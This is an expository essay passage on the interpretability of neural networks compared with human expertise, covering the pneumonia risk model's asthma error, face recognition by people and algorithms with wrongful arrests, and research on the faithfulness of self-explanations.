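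The left side is the log odds of death. On the right, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, each $f_j$ is the curve for one finding, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair, such as age and cancer. A curve can have any shape, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. A doctor can view all 56 terms as graphs. The height of each graph shows how much a value adds to the risk.

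The model calculates a patient's risk by adding terms to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% chance of death. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure), the total falls to −1.15 and the predicted risk to 24%.

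An expert who thinks this is wrong can delete the asthma term, which returns the risk to 30%, or replace it with a positive one. A term of +0.3 would make the risk 37%. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the model's predictions overall. The small steering network, by contrast, had no single number that someone could delete to remove "grass".

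The expert has to choose the corrected value, though, because the data contain almost nothing about asthma patients who stayed at home. Caruana warns in the 2017 account that removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is not enough. Findings that go along with asthma can take over some of its effect. For example, a retrained model could recognise many of the same patients by their wheezing, which is one of the 46 findings.

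The graphs showed patterns that the rules had not. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The fault was in the records, which stored normal readings as zero, the same value used for missing ones.

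So the researchers had a readable model in the 1990s and still missed two suspicious patterns in the data, because that model had no rules about them. Models also get harder to read as they grow. The same paper describes an additive model with more than 4,000 terms for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody would carefully study a graph for each one. The researchers instead sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk and looked at the top few. This helps explain a prediction, but they could easily miss a rare, dangerous term.

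### What readability cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes after the fact. An explanation from a second, simpler model may not accurately describe the black box. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised findings.

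The pneumonia models are a fair test of that last claim. A common measure of their accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The researchers had a second set of records covering 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used these records to predict death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care.

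| Model | AUC on the 14,199 patients | AUC on the 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | not given | 0.851 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | not tested |
| Best neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |

On the larger set, the additive model's score was very close to the network's. Caruana and colleagues report that the network beat logistic regression there by about 0.02, but they don't give its exact score.

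On the smaller set, choosing the readable rules over the network would have lost very little accuracy, and possibly none. The network scored 0.86 and the rule learner 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Caruana and colleagues compare the network with logistic regression, which scored 0.77, and call the margin wide. But something had gone wrong with the regression. Its score fell from 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps, as Cooper and colleagues suggest, because of how it selected its variables.

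This supports Rudin's argument when records are made up of named findings, but much less when they are images. A model receives an X-ray as a grid of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how risk varies with the brightness of one pixel.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

X-ray networks can have a similar problem. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from large US hospital systems. The networks often performed worse on images from other hospitals than on new images from the hospitals they were trained on. The researchers also found that a network could identify an image's hospital system with very few errors. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from one system than in the others, so a network could predict the diagnosis fairly well just by recognising the hospital system.

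This is the same kind of shortcut as the grass verge, and a network that used it would score well in a test at the original hospitals. The researchers could expose the weakness by testing the networks at a different hospital, without first working out what the hidden units represented. Such a test is useful to anyone who has to rely on an image network, but it only covers the differences between the hospitals the researchers tried.

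Testing the model at another hospital would be less useful for catching the asthma problem. If doctors there also rushed asthma patients to intensive care, the model would still predict their outcomes well.

### Lithium, and whether a trial would have caught the error

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in a 2019 article. He points out that doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it works, and that medicine has many other treatments whose mechanism is unknown or was once misunderstood. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use harmful treatments. He concludes that carefully testing how well a system performs should often matter more than explaining how it works.

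London has a good point about what a trial measures. The test on 4,352 old records checked the model's predictions against who had died under the usual care. A trial compares patients' outcomes when doctors use the model with outcomes when they don't, which is the comparison needed for the asthma problem. This doesn't require anyone to look inside the model.

Cooper and colleagues had proposed such a trial in 1997. They would give randomly chosen doctors access to the model and see whether those doctors sent more patients home without harming them. A controlled trial they cite in their 2005 paper suggests this was practical. It included 1,743 pneumonia patients, and doctors who could see a model's predictions of death used fewer hospital resources, with no harm to patients' well-being.

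A trial of that size probably wouldn't have caught the asthma error. Suppose half the patients, about 870, have doctors who use the model. Suppose 60 of those patients have asthma, and the doctors send home 40 whom they would otherwise have admitted, raising their risk of death from 2% to 7%. (All the figures except the size of the trial are invented.) That would cause two extra deaths on average. If 5% of the 870 would have died anyway, there would be about 44 deaths, and chance alone would commonly move that total up or down by six or so. Two more deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance. If the model also helped other patients, the overall result might even look good.

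The researchers could count asthma patients separately, but they would be comparing only a few deaths, and they would need a reason to single out asthma, which the readable rule provided. A much larger trial might reveal the problem without that rule, but more of the people it was meant to protect would die.

In practice, doctors would probably have overridden the model, because a doctor who believes that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous is unlikely to send an asthma patient home on the basis of a low risk score. This would protect patients during the trial, but it would also hide the error from the researchers. Patients would be at risk again if a hospital later used the model with less supervision, or if doctors came to trust it more than their own judgement.

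A good trial result also carries over to new patients more easily for a drug than for a model. A network that relies on traces of the X-ray machine in its images might work differently after a hospital buys a new machine, while lithium would work the same. If a trial does find harm, it may not show which part of the model to repair.

Trials can still give strong evidence for an opaque system. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women attending breast screening to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists used the score to decide whether one or two of them should read it. AI-supported screening found more cancers with considerably less reading by radiologists. The extra cancers could have been harmless,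 so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI-supported group did no worse on that measure.

This is close to what London asks for, and it didn't require anyone to explain the network's scores. But the trial tested radiologists working with the system, so it doesn't show that the system would be safe on its own. Mammography also avoids the problem that produced the asthma rule, because the ward a woman is sent to doesn't affect whether she has a tumour. The pneumonia model learned to predict an outcome that depended on how doctors had treated the patients.

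### What the doctors could explain

If human cognition is a fair comparison, doctors should be no better than the network at saying how they reach their decisions. The evidence from the pneumonia study is mixed.

Doctors could say a lot about which facts mattered. They chose the 46 findings and divided measurements such as age and blood pressure into medically sensible ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC dropped by only about 0.01. The doctors could also state a policy of treating asthma with pneumonia as an emergency, and give reasons that another doctor could check. Similarly, a radiologist can point to a white patch in the lung on an X-ray so that a colleague can look at it.

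Their accounts did not cover how they weighed everything together. Cooper and colleagues report that doctors in Pittsburgh and Boston appeared to manage pneumonia differently. In the 2005 study's test set, doctors had sent home 18 patients whom the network would have admitted, and three of them later died or had a severe complication or emergency. The doctors may have had good reasons, including the patients' wishes, but the study's records do not contain those reasons.

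The additive model's curve for age also has an odd jump in the risk of death at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, "either consciously or subconsciously", though they add that the jump may be an accident of the data. If the first suggestion is right, a graph of the patients' outcomes shows the effect of a habit that the doctors had never described.

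A radiologist who points to a white patch may also be unable to say how they noticed it, or why it looked like pneumonia and not an old scar. The patch still justifies the diagnosis, just as the doctors' reasons justified their worry about asthma. Those reasons came from outside the 14,199 records, and without them the researchers would have had no grounds to doubt the rule.

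## Recognising a face: people and networks

Recognising a face is the usual example of something people do well and cannot explain. Michael Polanyi used it at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to illustrate his claim that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a face they know from a million others, he wrote, but usually cannot say how. The example seems well suited to comparing people with neural networks, because people also rely on face recognition where mistakes are serious. Border officers compare travellers with their passports, and juries convict defendants on eyewitness testimony. Neural networks now do similar work, so researchers can test both on the same photographs.

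### What a description leaves out

Polanyi (1962) noted in *Tacit Knowing* that a description of a person usually fits millions of other people, though an acquaintance could tell him from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time tried to improve on descriptions with a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness picked the closest ones and the police assembled them into a likeness, but it could serve only as one clue among others. Even a photograph might not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised him only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about.

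Polanyi explained this by proposing that people rely on the features of a face while attending to the whole. They know each feature only through what it contributes to the whole, and it looks different in isolation. He took this idea from Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how people perceive wholes, and made it a model for all knowledge, from tool use to scientific discovery. Preston (2022) argues in *Gestalt Epistemology* that the model suits some of these cases better than others and that the cases share no common pattern. If he is right, what is true of recognising faces may not be true of a pilot's or doctor's judgement.

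Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, doubts that the features by which someone recognises a thing have to be hidden from them. Polanyi had said that he could pick out his own raincoat among twenty others without knowing clearly how. Thornton replies that the owner may be looking at the features that matter, such as the shape of a sleeve, but lack a tailor's vocabulary to describe them. The owner could still convey something, though not in words alone, by pointing to the sleeve and saying that it looks like *this*.

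Polanyi allowed that someone might discover what a skilled person relies on, such as how cyclists keep their balance, but his point was that cyclists can ride without knowing this.

### Describing a robber

In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. They showed people a video of a staged bank robbery and asked half of them to describe the robber in writing, while the others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of photographs. The people who had described him identified him about 25 percentage points less often. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, became a standard example in psychology textbooks. But the experiments were small, later ones found a smaller effect on average, and Schooler (2014) himself said the finding was sometimes difficult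 to replicate.

In *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014), 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After a 20-minute crossword, they looked at eight faces and could answer that the robber was not among them.

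That order was a mistake. The organisers had meant to put the crossword before the description, as one of the laboratories noticed. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run a second round in the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories took part. The 1990 paper included an experiment in each order, so each round can be compared with the matching experiment. The figures below show the percentage-point change in correct identifications among people who described the robber.

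| Order of tasks | 1990 result | 2014 result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, crossword, line-up | −22 | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Crossword, describe, line-up | −25 | −16.3 | −20.5 to −12.1 |

So the effect is real, and it is much larger when people describe the robber after a delay and see the line-up straight afterwards. But swapping the tasks changed two delays, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell which one mattered. If the harm arises only when a line-up immediately follows a description, it will seldom affect police work, where some time usually passes between the two, but if it depends on the delay between the crime and the description, it could affect most witnesses.

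It is also unclear whether describing a face damages the memory of it. Among the people who answered wrongly, those who had described the robber were less likely to pick an innocent person and more likely to say that the robber was absent. The difference was about 12 points in the first round and 15 in the second. Describing him may just have made people more cautious, and because every line-up contained the robber, extra caution could only reduce the number of correct answers. Line-ups without him would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

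On either explanation, asking a person to describe a face can change their later judgement, whereas inspecting a network does not change its output.

### Friends and strangers

The face in Polanyi's example is one the person already knows. People do far worse with strangers. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* describes an experiment in which people sorted 40 photographs into a separate pile for each person shown. The photographs showed only two people, 20 times each. The 20 participants who did not know the two faces each made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5. Participants who knew the faces were almost perfect. According to *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, the faces belonged to Dutch celebrities, and the participants who did not know them were British.

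People also make mistakes when the photographs are nearly ideal. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* reports an experiment in which participants looked for a stranger's face in an array of ten. The pictures were all taken on the same day, from the front and in good light, but participants were still wrong about 30% of the time.

Familiarity can help even when there is very little to see. *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections* tested people on tiny images of faces reflected in the eye of someone in a photograph. Participants who knew the faces matched them correctly 84% of the time, and those who didn't were correct 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

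Professional experience does not seem to make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. On a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was not related to their time in the job or amount of training. Members of the public vary just as widely. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, museum visitors averaged 82% on a standard matching test, with individual scores from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

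Recognising a friend and matching a stranger's face may even be different abilities. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reviews experiments in which people who did well with strangers' faces also tended to do well on the same kind of task with upside-down faces, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82 (1 is a perfect correlation). Yet skill with upright strangers' faces was almost unrelated to skill with familiar ones. The experimenters concluded that people matching strangers' faces are partly just comparing two pictures, because the pictures are all they have.

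The comparison with human face recognition is persuasive because it brings to mind recognising friends, but border checks and most police line-ups involve strangers. People do trust officers and witnesses who cannot explain how they recognise a face, but the evidence suggests they do so more than they should.

### Reading faces from a monkey's neurons

A monkey cannot report how it recognises a face, but neuroscientists have learned a good deal about what its brain encodes about faces. In a 2017 study, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 neurons in macaque monkeys. The method had five steps.

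1. They took photographs of human faces and marked the same points on each, such as the corners of the eyes. The positions of the points gave the shape of a face. A program then stretched every face to a common shape, and the remaining pattern of light and dark gave its appearance.
2. A statistical method found the main ways in which the faces varied. A few dozen numbers could then describe a face, and a program could draw the face from its numbers.
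3. They showed many of these drawn faces to monkeys and recorded from neurons in parts of the brain that respond strongly to faces.
4. For each neuron, they fitted an equation that related its rate of firing to a weighted sum of the face's numbers.
5. They then worked backwards. Given the firing rates for a face that they had left out of the fitting, they calculated its numbers and drew it.

The drawings looked very much like the faces the monkeys had seen.

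A small invented case shows how working backwards is possible. Suppose two numbers describe a face, *w* for its width and *d* for the darkness of its skin, both measured from the average. Two neurons fire at these rates:

$$r_1 = 20 + 3w + 4d, \qquad r_2 = 20 + 4w - 3d$$

If the rates are 30 and 25, then $3w + 4d = 10$ and $4w - 3d = 5$, which gives $w = 2$ and $d = 1$. Neither neuron alone could identify the face. The first would also fire at 30 for a much narrower and darker face with $w = -2$ and $d = 4$. Chang and Tsao found that real neurons also responded alike to faces that looked quite different to a person, as long as the weighted sum stayed the same.

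The code was simpler than one in which individual neurons stand for particular people or features, which had seemed plausible before this work. Still, no monkey or person could have described it by introspection. As in the toy networks that stored three features in two units, an investigator had to find the right directions before the activity made sense.

The study is a limited account of recognition. The faces were artificial and looked straight ahead, so they lacked most of the variation that misled the British sorters. The equations describe how the neurons represent a face in view, but not how a brain compares that face with a memory and recognises it as an uncle's. The subjects were also monkeys, whose brains are similar to human ones in this respect but not identical.

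### How a network compares two faces

Polanyi's point also mattered to computer scientists, who tried for decades to give programs explicit knowledge. An essay in Communications of the ACM explains that this failed for faces because people have no conscious theory of how they recognise them, so they could not write one into a program. Neural networks avoided this problem by learning from labelled photographs, so nobody had to explain how to recognise a face.

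A typical system first finds the face in a photograph and lines it up so that the eyes fall in standard places. The network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, often a few hundred. To compare two photographs, the system calculates the distance between their lists and reports a match if it is below a threshold.

Suppose the lists had only three numbers each (these are invented):

| Photograph | List |
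|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 |
| B | 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 |

The distance from A to B is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, and the distance from A to C is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.06$. With a threshold of 0.6, the system classifies A and B as the same person and A and C as different people.

Training has to produce lists for which this works. One common method takes three photographs at a time, two of the same person (A and B) and one of somebody else (C), and reduces the error

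$$\max\big(0,\ d(A,B)^2 - d(A,C)^2 + m\big)$$

where *d* is the distance and *m* is a safety margin. The error is zero once C is further from A than B is, by at least the margin. With *m* at 0.2, the three photographs above give 0.02 − 1.13 + 0.2, which is negative, so they would cause no change to the weights. If C had been closer to A, backpropagation would have moved the weights so as to push C away and pull B in. Nothing in this procedure requires any number in the list to stand for something with a name, such as the width of the nose.

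A looser threshold produces more false matches, in which the system links two different people, but fewer misses, in which it fails to link two photographs of the same person. Engineers can choose the balance and measure both error rates more precisely than anyone can with a border officer.

A rate that sounds tiny can still be too high for a particular use. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At a passport gate, where it compares each traveller with one photograph, about one impostor in a million would get through, at least if impostors carried passports chosen at random. Now suppose the police search for a suspect in a database of ten million photographs:

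$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

The search will return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the system finds him, he is one of eleven names, so a name picked at random has a 9% chance of being his. If he is not in the database, every name is wrong. The police could set a stricter threshold that gives one false match in a hundred million comparisons. Then only about one search in ten would return an innocent person, but the system would miss more culprits, especially in poor photographs.

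The calculation is too simple because it treats every innocent person as equally likely to match. Relatives and lookalikes of the person in the image are much more likely to match, and a bigger database contains more of them. Many police systems also return a fixed number of the most similar faces, even if none is a close match, so officers always get a list of candidates.

### People and networks on the same test

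Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published the best-known direct comparison in 2018. They gave forensic face examiners, other specialists and untrained students the same small set of deliberately difficult photo pairs. Participants rated how sure they were that each pair showed one person or two. The researchers also ran four algorithms, developed between 2015 and 2017, on the same pairs.

The forensic examiners were the most accurate group of people and the students were the least accurate, although some students did better than some examiners. The oldest algorithm was about as accurate as the students, and the newest was about as accurate as the examiners. The examiners had been free to work slowly and use their own tools. So training and careful methods may help some specialists, even though experience checking passports does not appear to.

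Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings of pairs of judges, and found that an examiner paired with the best algorithm was more accurate than a pair of examiners. One would expect this if people and networks tend to make different mistakes, so that each can correct some of the other's.

Police and passport offices rarely average ratings like this. They have software produce a list of candidates and ask a person to choose. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested this with real passport photographs and commercial software. Untrained participants were wrong on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students. Because people made the final decision, the whole system was only about half as accurate as benchmark tests of the software would suggest.

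The software had also made their task harder by picking out the strangers who looked most like the target. People also find it difficult to overrule a machine. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces that sometimes carried a label, supposedly from an automated system, stating whether the two faces matched. On pairs showing different people, they were right about 40% to 69% of the time when the system gave no answer, and generally did worse when the label was wrong. A human check on a network is therefore weaker than it sounds if the person sees the network's answer first.

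The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests of algorithms alone. It found that the best algorithms failed far less often in 2018 than in 2014 when searching databases of millions of people, and developers have continued to submit better ones since. A 2019 NIST report found that many algorithms made false matches many times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, though the most accurate algorithms tended to show smaller differences. An algorithm that averages one false match in a million can therefore have a much higher rate for some groups.

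The network's rate of one in a million and the passport officers' 14% come from different kinds of test, so they do not show that the network is 140,000 times better. Tests of algorithms mostly compare people at random, and most random pairs look nothing alike. The officers saw photographs that a fraudster might plausibly use. Phillips and colleagues gave people and networks the same pairs, and the best of each performed similarly.

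### When the match is wrong

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. A face-recognition search using a blurry frame from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. Officers then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. He was innocent, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Her photograph had also come from a face-recognition search, and this time the victim picked it out.

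In both cases a person had apparently confirmed the network's answer. But a search of a large database finds the people who look most like the image, so it can easily turn up innocent lookalikes. If the police put a lookalike in a line-up, a witness is quite likely to choose that person. The witness's choice is therefore much weaker evidence than if the police had found the suspect another way, such as through a fingerprint.

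Human witnesses make the same mistake. When Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina, was raped in 1984, she studied her attacker's face so that she could identify him later. She picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs and then from a live line-up. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA showed that another man had committed the rape. Mistaken identification by witnesses contributed to most of the first few hundred American convictions that DNA evidence overturned.

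An experiment in a Dutch town suggests that Thompson's second choice, which looked like confirmation of her first, may have been weak evidence. A man asked passers-by for directions, and researchers later showed them six line-ups. *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* reports that 28% picked the man every time, while 5% picked the same wrong person every time. Witnesses who kept picking the same person were therefore usually right, but a jury hearing from only one of them could not tell whether that witness was.

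Courts do not ask eyewitnesses to explain how they recognise a face. In *Neil v. Biggers* (1972), the US Supreme Court listed what judges should consider when police may have steered a witness towards a suspect: how well the witness could see, how much attention they paid, how certain they were, how much time had passed and how accurate their earlier description was. The first three depend largely on what witnesses say about themselves. The description is also a doubtful guide, because a person can recognise a face without being able to describe it. In England and Wales, when a case depends on a disputed identification, the judge must warn the jury that a convincing witness can be mistaken, a rule set in *Turnbull* in 1977.

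These questions often aren't asked about algorithmic matches, because police treat the matches as leads. The prosecution then relies on the witness who confirmed the match, and the defence may not hear about the search. Some courts have begun to change this. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to information about the software that had matched him, including its error rates. Williams sued, and under a 2024 settlement Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

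These rules are stricter about the software than the law is about an eyewitness, whose word alone can still support a conviction in many courts. The size of the search justifies this difference better than opacity does, since neither the witness nor the software can explain the match. A witness who recognises a neighbour has compared the culprit with a few hundred known faces, while the software has compared him with millions of strangers.

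### Three meanings of "hard to state"

When people say face recognition is hard to explain, they may mean that the person or network doing it cannot say how it works, that nobody knows how it works, or that no short description of it exists. People comparing networks with humans easily slip from one claim to another, though each can be true without the others.

Chick sexing shows that even when experts don't explain how they recognise something, the explanation may be known. Poultry farmers want to separate male and female chicks within a day of hatching. Thornton's essay points out that the anatomical difference had been described in print, contrary to the story philosophers often tell of chick sexers as experts who cannot explain their skill. A Japanese farmer who had read about the difference taught himself to see it by starting with 60-day-old chicks and working down to younger ones.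 Beginners often learned from diagrams, which they later stopped needing. After four to six weeks of training they were about 95% accurate, and experienced workers reached 98% at a thousand or more chicks an hour.

How people match faces is even less well understood. Fysh and Bindemann (2022) write in *Understanding face matching* that psychologists have made comparatively little progress towards a theory of how people match strangers' faces. They found that people were more often right about two photographs of one person when the photographs looked similar, and about two different people when they looked different. But a face that was easy to match with another photograph of the same person was not especially easy to tell apart from someone else's, and nobody has fully explained why. Psychologists have nevertheless counted how often people fail to match two photographs of one person or wrongly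 match two different people, so they know roughly how common both mistakes are.

A short description may be missing even where everything else is available. In principle, 33 yes-or-no questions could single out anyone alive if each one split the remaining people in half, since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. But people have no words for the qualities these questions would have to cover, and the answers would have to stay the same when the person grew a beard or turned away from the light. A network's list of a few hundred numbers is a fairly short description of a face, but its instructions for producing that list from any photograph take up millions of weights, and nobody has found a brief version of them. There is also no written definition of "the same face" that an engineer could check those instructions against.

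We can't tell from these facts how reliable a recogniser is. People are excellent at recognising their friends but can say little about how they do it, which is a fair counterexample to the claim that nobody can foresee the failures of an opaque system. They are much worse at comparing the faces of two strangers, even though they can often say more about how they did it, perhaps by pointing to the ears or the jaw.

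*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) describes recognising someone as knowing how to do something, and notes that we check such knowledge by asking the person to do it. If a ten-year-old called Francesca claims to know her Uncle John by sight, her family can see whether she picks him out, and would not ask her for a theory. The paper argues that neural networks generally have this kind of knowledge but lack the kind that comes with a rationale, such as an astronomer's reasons for expecting the sun to rise.

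As a medical student, Polanyi encountered the same sort of test. Héder, in *Knowing your robot*, recounts how Polanyi's radiology professor could not say explicitly what students should look for in an X-ray of the lungs. Students learned by looking at films with someone who could already read them. Their teachers tested them on new X-rays for which there was already a confirmed answer. Engineers test a face-recognition network in much the same way, using photographs it was not trained on, of people whose identities they already know.

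A test of this kind only covers conditions like those it was done in. Thornton mentions Polynesian navigators who could take small canoes across hundreds of miles of open sea but couldn't explain on land how they did it. Their skill worked only in the waters and winds they knew. Francesca may fail to recognise her uncle in a photograph from his twenties. Likewise, a network's low error rate on passport photographs gave the Detroit police little reason to trust its result for a dark, blurry frame from a shop's security camera.

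## Explaining one's own answer: people and language models

People can rarely say how they recognised a face, but they can usually readily give reasons for liking a friend or taking a job. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noticed this difference and asked where the reasons come from.

A person's account of how they reached an answer helps only if it is faithful to the process that produced the answer. This matters to the opacity argument because many people who think neural networks are too opaque for safety-critical work assume that a person in the same job could at least explain each decision. Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, can now give reasons too, so researchers can test whether explanations from people and from models are faithful.

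### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but when the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The psychologists found this by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes.)

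In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered simple questions. The researchers expected those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but hardly anyone gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

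People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than other students did, yet 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a cause usually pick one that seems plausible. Noise from a power saw is a plausible reason to dislike a film, but few people would think stockings are well made because they lie on the right. One of their experiments, which used a passage from a novel, supports this. Readers said that a description of a messy crib had made the story more moving, and readers whose version lacked the description predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups were wrong, because the two versions moved readers equally.

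The theory also predicts that people will often be right about why they acted. If a driver swerves to avoid a dog and says so, the obvious cause is the real one. But a stranger watching would give the same explanation, so a correct self-report doesn't show that the driver has any special access to their own mind.

### What the stockings leave open

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in these experiments. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Subjects were also questioned after they had made their decisions, and might have done better if they had been told to watch their own thinking.

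It is also hard to draw conclusions about individuals from a group result. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of shoppers chose the four pairs, from left to right (invented shares that fit the four-to-one ratio). About 21 of the 52 would then have chosen the right-most pair, compared with about 13 if position had no effect. So position need only have changed the choices of about eight people, and the other 13 who chose that pair could truthfully have said that position made no difference. The experiment shows that some people were wrong about position, but it can't show which ones.

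*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that people who use the stocking case against introspection have not identified what we should expect introspection to reveal. A shopper might, for instance, correctly report that she chose the right-hand pair because it seemed smoother, without knowing what made it seem smoother. Part of her self-report would then be accurate, but an engineer or a crash investigator usually wants to know the underlying cause.

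### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people sometimes explain a choice they never made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces. Each participant pointed to the more attractive face, and the experimenter slid that photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

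Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing the swap when the two women's faces looked very different, though they did somewhat better when they could take as long as they wanted to choose.

Most participants then explained why they had preferred the woman in the photo they were holding. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it could not have been the reason for their choice. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped faces scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores were about the same for swapped faces as for real choices.

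Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. They suggest that people may also make up explanations for their real choices, since these were so hard to tell apart from explanations for the swapped ones. But a few participants were evidently still reporting something about their real choice, because their reasons fitted only the face they had originally chosen. For example, they praised the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

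The group later got similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. Psychologists have since extended the finding to economic, political and moral choices, according to *People confabulate with high confidence*, a paper on when people invent reasons.

However, a participant who misses the swap isn't necessarily misreporting a decision. Someone who trusts the experimenter has little reason to check the photograph, and may just be describing what is attractive about the face they see. The experiment shows that a confident, detailed reason is weak evidence about why somebody made a choice, but it doesn't measure how often people's reasons are wrong when nobody has tricked them.

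### Norvig's case against asking for explanations

Peter Norvig, then research director at Google, used findings like these in 2017 to question demands for "explainable AI". At a talk in Sydney, reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said that people make a decision first and explain it when asked, and that their explanation may not be the true one. He suggested that machine learning might come to work the same way, with one system trained to produce answers and another to explain them.

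Norvig argued that a single explanation cannot be trusted on its own, not that explanations are useless. A lender, whether a person or a machine, may cite a lack of collateral when the real reason for turning down an applicant was their skin colour. An auditor could compare many decisions to find a bias that no single decision would reveal.

This is good advice for detecting discrimination, where the auditor knows which groups to compare. It would have been less useful for the pneumonia model, whose predictions about asthma patients matched the hospital records. His summary of the psychology is also too broad, because people can describe their reasoning fairly well for some everyday decisions.

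### People who could say what mattered to them

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers estimated the same thing from their choices.

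The simplest version of their method assumes that a person gives each option a value by multiplying every attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

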